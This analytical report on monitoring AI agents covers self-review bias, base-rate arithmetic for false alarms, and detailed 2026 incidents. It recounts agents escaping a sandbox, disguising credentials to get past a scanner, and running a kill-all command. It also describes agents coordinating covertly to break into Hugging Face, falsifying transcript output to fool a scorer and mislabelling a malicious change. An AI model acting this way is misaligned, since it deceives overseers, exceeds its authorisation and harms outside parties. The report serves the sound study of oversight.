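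Finally, some harm depends on facts that are not in the text. The public link is a leak if the folder holds customer records and normal business if it holds a press release, and the file name may not show which it holds. Naihin and colleagues tested their monitor with parts of its input removed one at a time. Removing the agent's previous response did the most damage, lowering precision from 82.1 to 77.4 percent while recall hardly changed. Their inspection suggested that the extra false alarms came from plausibly safe outputs for which the task description alone didn't define what counted as on-task. Missing facts led to false alarms in that test, but with the hallway sensor that might detect carbon monoxide, they could cause a monitor to miss harm.

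*PreAct-Bench* gives the monitor a description of the task and the situation, so its scores may overstate how well the same models would do with only a memory file. A developer could let the monitor open files and look up accounts, which would supply much of the missing information but give another AI system access to private data. The monitor would still miss some harmful entries, because some notes, like the waived confirmation that led to an unsafe payment, look harmless even to a reader with all the facts.

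### Leniency towards a model's own actions

Developers often have a model check its own work, for instance by asking a coding agent to review the change it has just written. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes the model lenient. They had ten models rate code and computer actions. Each action appeared either in a user's message at the start of a new conversation or in the model's own output, which the model then rated in the same reply or the next one.

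AUROC measures how well the ratings separated correct code from incorrect code. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the code in its next reply, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply as the code. The AUROC fell mostly because GPT-5 gave higher ratings to its incorrect solutions, which are the ones a reviewer is meant to catch.

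The effect on safety judgments could be much larger. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious planted instruction if it had just written that code itself. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after disclosing them itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

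Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten if the code appeared in a new conversation. The bias comes mainly from the action appearing in the model's own earlier output. This supports Herd's proposal to have a new instance review each plan, though an instance of the same model would still share the planner's tendencies. It also supports monitoring stored plans, provided that the program loads each plan into a separate conversation. An agent that has to approve its own plan at the end of a long session is judging its own earlier output, which is the condition in which Khullar and colleagues found the bias.

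A developer could easily overlook this problem because people often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by other models or humans. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the code as Claude's own. A developer who tested only on such examples would conclude that the format didn't matter, then deploy a monitor that did worse on its own actions.

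### False alarms when harm is rare

Even a very good monitor raises mostly false alarms if few of the stores it reads are harmful. Suppose a company checks 1,000,000 stores, 100 of which contain a harmful goal or plan, using a monitor with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. The monitor would correctly flag about 95 stores and wrongly flag about 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and no guardrail that Lin and colleagues tested came close to that combination of recall and false-positive rate.

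true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. If a person needs 15 minutes to investigate each one, the company pays for about 2,500 hours of work to find 95 harmful agents, and it misses the other five. So few alarms are correct because harm is rare. If 8 percent of the stores were harmful, 89 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

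For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01 percent, and few tests are large enough to establish that. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n harmless cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. GPT-5.4 had a perfect record in *PreAct-Bench*, but even after 1,000 ethical runs without a false alarm, its true rate could be 0.3 percent, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms across the company's stores. Showing that a monitor's rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

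The company could send each alarm to a second monitor. If the second monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, a manageable number. But two language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes. A strange but harmless note that causes a false alarm in one will often cause a false alarm in the other, and both may miss the same harmful plan. A better second check would use different evidence, such as the agent's bank transfers or the conversation that led to a note.

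### What a clean audit is worth

The calculation so far assumes that every harmful agent has its aim written in the store. Suppose instead that only 60 percent do. The monitor catches 95 percent of these. The others have stores that look like those of harmless agents, so the monitor flags them only by accident, at its false-positive rate of 1 percent. The chance that it flags a harmful agent is then

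0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.574

or about 57 percent. A developer who quoted the 95 percent would be describing how well the monitor reads, not how many harmful agents it finds.

Now suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a particular agent is harmful, perhaps because of a complaint. The monitor reads its store and raises no alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the agent is harmful is now

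(0.05 × 0.426) / (0.05 × 0.426 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.022

where 0.426 is the chance that the monitor misses a harmful agent and 0.99 is the chance that it correctly passes a harmless one. The clean audit has lowered the probability from 5 percent to about 2.2 percent. The next table shows how much this depends on the share of harmful agents that write their aim down. That share is illustrative too, like the 5 percent.

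| Harmful agents that write their aim down | Chance of an alarm for a harmful agent | Probability of harm after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 57% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 4.1% |
| 0% | 1% | 5.0% |

The investigator would learn much more from an alarm than from a clean result. In the 60 percent case, an alarm would raise the probability of harm from 5 percent to about 75 percent. Alarms are much more informative here than in the company's mass screening because the investigator already put the probability of harm at 5 percent, whereas only 0.01 percent of the company's stores were harmful.

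Even a monitor that recognised every written aim and never raised a false alarm would lower the probability of a harmful aim after a clean result only from 2.2 percent to 2.1. The remaining risk comes almost entirely from agents whose stores contain nothing to find. A second clean reading, independent of the first, would also leave the probability at about 2.1 percent, for the same reason. To get it much lower, the investigator would need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent having written its aim down, such as a year of transfers that all went to the same bank.

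## What monitoring has caught in real use

A company that monitors its agents in real use learns only of the failures that somebody notices, so it can't count a monitor's misses as researchers can when they build a test set and know which runs are harmful. Two detailed accounts from 2026 concern agents at OpenAI, and in both, the agents' own text was important evidence.

### A monitor that follows the whole run

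OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. When OpenAI's staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to restrict its outside access, and then published its result. Earlier models had given up when faced with the sandbox. A monitor that read only the two instructions would have found neither harmful and could at most have noticed that they conflicted.

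In another case, the text was much more revealing. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and said, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so to get around the scanner. OpenAI uses the case to show that each step of a run can look acceptable when the whole is not. The case also supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, since a fairly weak monitor could have understood the explanation, although the model made no attempt to hide its purpose.

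OpenAI responded with a monitor that checks the run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue but also wants the task finished.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by re-creating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to connect to some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which had no effect only because the command timed out. If OpenAI rated this action as low severity because it did no damage, the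 rating is a poor guide to the damage a similar command could do.

OpenAI gives no recall or false-positive rate for this test. The test covers only situations OpenAI already knew about, so it can't measure how often the monitor would miss new ones. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but this is reassuring only if its monitoring would have noticed one. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and was still tuning it to interrupt less, so false alarms were probably a practical burden.

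OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it concluded that agents in its research environment had probably broken into another company's systems.

### The messages behind the Hugging Face break-in

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software service they all used.

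METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, conducted its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Redwood Research. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The board was shared storage for many agents. When a fault reset an agent's working environment, the agent lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. Some agents seem to have kept backup notes there for that reason.

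An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 had started the board after concluding that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a larger budget arrived, and PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of findings and projects. The newcomer's reasoning shows that it used the file, because it decided not to inspect some source code that the file listed as already inspected. It later sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. METR did not rerun the newcomer without the notes, but these agents clearly made much more use of inherited text than the ones whose notes researchers replaced with filler.

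Deleting the text did not end the behaviour. Agents had used an earlier board in the same service, and on 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. By 8 July, newly launched agents were leaving messages again. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the research model behind most of them had gone through training while an earlier board existed, so it may have learned the habit then. But PHASEONE10841's reasoning shows it developing the idea over about seven hours from what it noticed around it, so it may have invented the board independently. Either way, the same model could produce the scheme again without a stored plan, as the commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's post had argued.

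### What the agents wrote about their motives

METR read the agents' chains of thought and concluded that they had carried out the attack mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Most of them had little need of answers, because the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board. From outside, the attack looked like the theft of answers, and Fortune (2026) reported that the models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

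That belief was false. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An investigator who had only a list of the agents' commands would have found this mistake very hard to discover.

METR used a language model to identify the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents stated in their reasoning during its busiest hour. An agent could state more than one reason.

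| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

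The language model judged that about 60 percent of these agents were mainly seeking the scorer, and about 30 percent were mainly seeking solutions or records of other runs. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset, which it regarded as manipulation. The proposing agent then dropped the idea. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

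Agents were less candid in text they wrote for outsiders. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as temporary network diagnostics. A monitor that relied on such descriptions would have approved the change, but one that read the agents' reasoning while they worked would often have found a plain statement that the attack was unauthorised.

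### Who read the messages, and when

OpenAI dates the first known message to 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such messages the next day. The table shows what people noticed after that.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using a board a month later |
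| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent | Hugging Face had already cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
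| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and connected it with Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack without knowing whose agent was responsible. At OpenAI, network activity and a failed service set off the alarms of late June and early July. Staff learned of the messages on 27 June because they were investigating one of these alarms, so the first warning did not come from reading the agents' text.

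The information also failed to reach the right people. OpenAI says responders identified the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of it and its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A monitor with perfect recall would not have solved this problem, because people already knew on 27 June that agents were exchanging messages and let the test continue.

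OpenAI also says that its product guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The agents ran without them because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's claim is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but METR and Redwood did not test it because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their scope.

### Why the record was hard to read

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, raw logs that included the agents' chains of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used language models to do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided.

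The messages were in a kind of English that other agents often understood at once, but the investigators needed a lot of context to follow. PHASEONE10841's first request for help was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". It meant that no other part of the program used the output of the flaw the agent had to exploit. The investigators initially thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Agents also gave ordinary words new meanings, such as calling an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag by an illegitimate route and so expected the scorer to reject the flag. A monitor that read these messages literally would have misunderstood them, though the investigators could work out the meaning from the agents' longer reasoning.

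Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, did most of the reading. METR found these readers unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summary of the disguised change to the Hugging Face project did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second reader then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR found no sign that Sol was lying, but isn't confident that METR would have noticed if it had been.

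Some of the raw logs were also false. Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, they found ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain falsified output. METR found only small, obvious tests of falsification, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". But its search missed at least one known case, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find. A developer who uses raw logs to check an agent's notes therefore has to record the logs where the agent can't alter them.

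The agents made little effort to alter their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but suggests they may have learned that scorers ignore this text, because OpenAI doesn't train on it. If so, the agents tampered only with text they expected a grader to read, which supports the advice of Baker and colleagues against penalising bad thoughts. A similar investigation of GPT-6 Astra might have less evidence to draw on, because that model's written reasoning is shorter and less informative.

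### Failures that nobody counted

Reports of caught failures don't show how often agents fail. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Even with a complete log of detected incidents, the companies would need to know how many runs they had checked and how many failures they had missed to calculate a failure rate.

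Two independent reviews of the same runs could provide an estimate of the misses. Suppose one review finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The second review found half of the failures that the first one did. If it finds half of all failures, the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the reviews found 25 different failures, so about five remain undiscovered. But if both reviewers are similar language models, they will miss some of the same failures, which will make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

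Outsiders also depend on what a developer discloses. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the published report. For commercial reasons, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR had to paraphrase other passages. METR took no payment and says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future when it made some decisions about the text.

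Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the investigating team, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team had not seen OpenAI's own report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. The evidence for what OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June, and how they responded, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's account of its new monitor for long runs involved no outside investigators.

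### A harmful act and a harmful value

The break-in was harmful, but it is less clear that the agents had a harmful value. OpenAI said the models were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", according to Fortune. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both statements could be true of an agent that regularly breaks into other people's systems when it can't complete a task. Such an agent wouldn't want to do damage, but its owners would still have good reason to call the tendency harmful.

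Some of the evidence points to such a tendency. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. OpenAI's agents had also tried to get around restrictions in May, while working on a spreadsheet and a protein file, though no one had told them to break into anything. But nearly all the agents in the attack ran on just two models, so their number is weak evidence about AI agents in general.

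Other evidence suggests that the agents' circumstances led to their behavior. The agents often had impossible tasks, ran with reduced safeguards and received requests from many other agents. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they treated those requests as instructions.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by rerunning the agents with one condition changed, such as giving them solvable tasks or removing the message board. If the agents still broke into outside systems, the impossible tasks or the other agents' requests, whichever had been removed, could not be the whole explanation. METR could not run this test on the research model used for about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and even OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use it. The agreed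 questions also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
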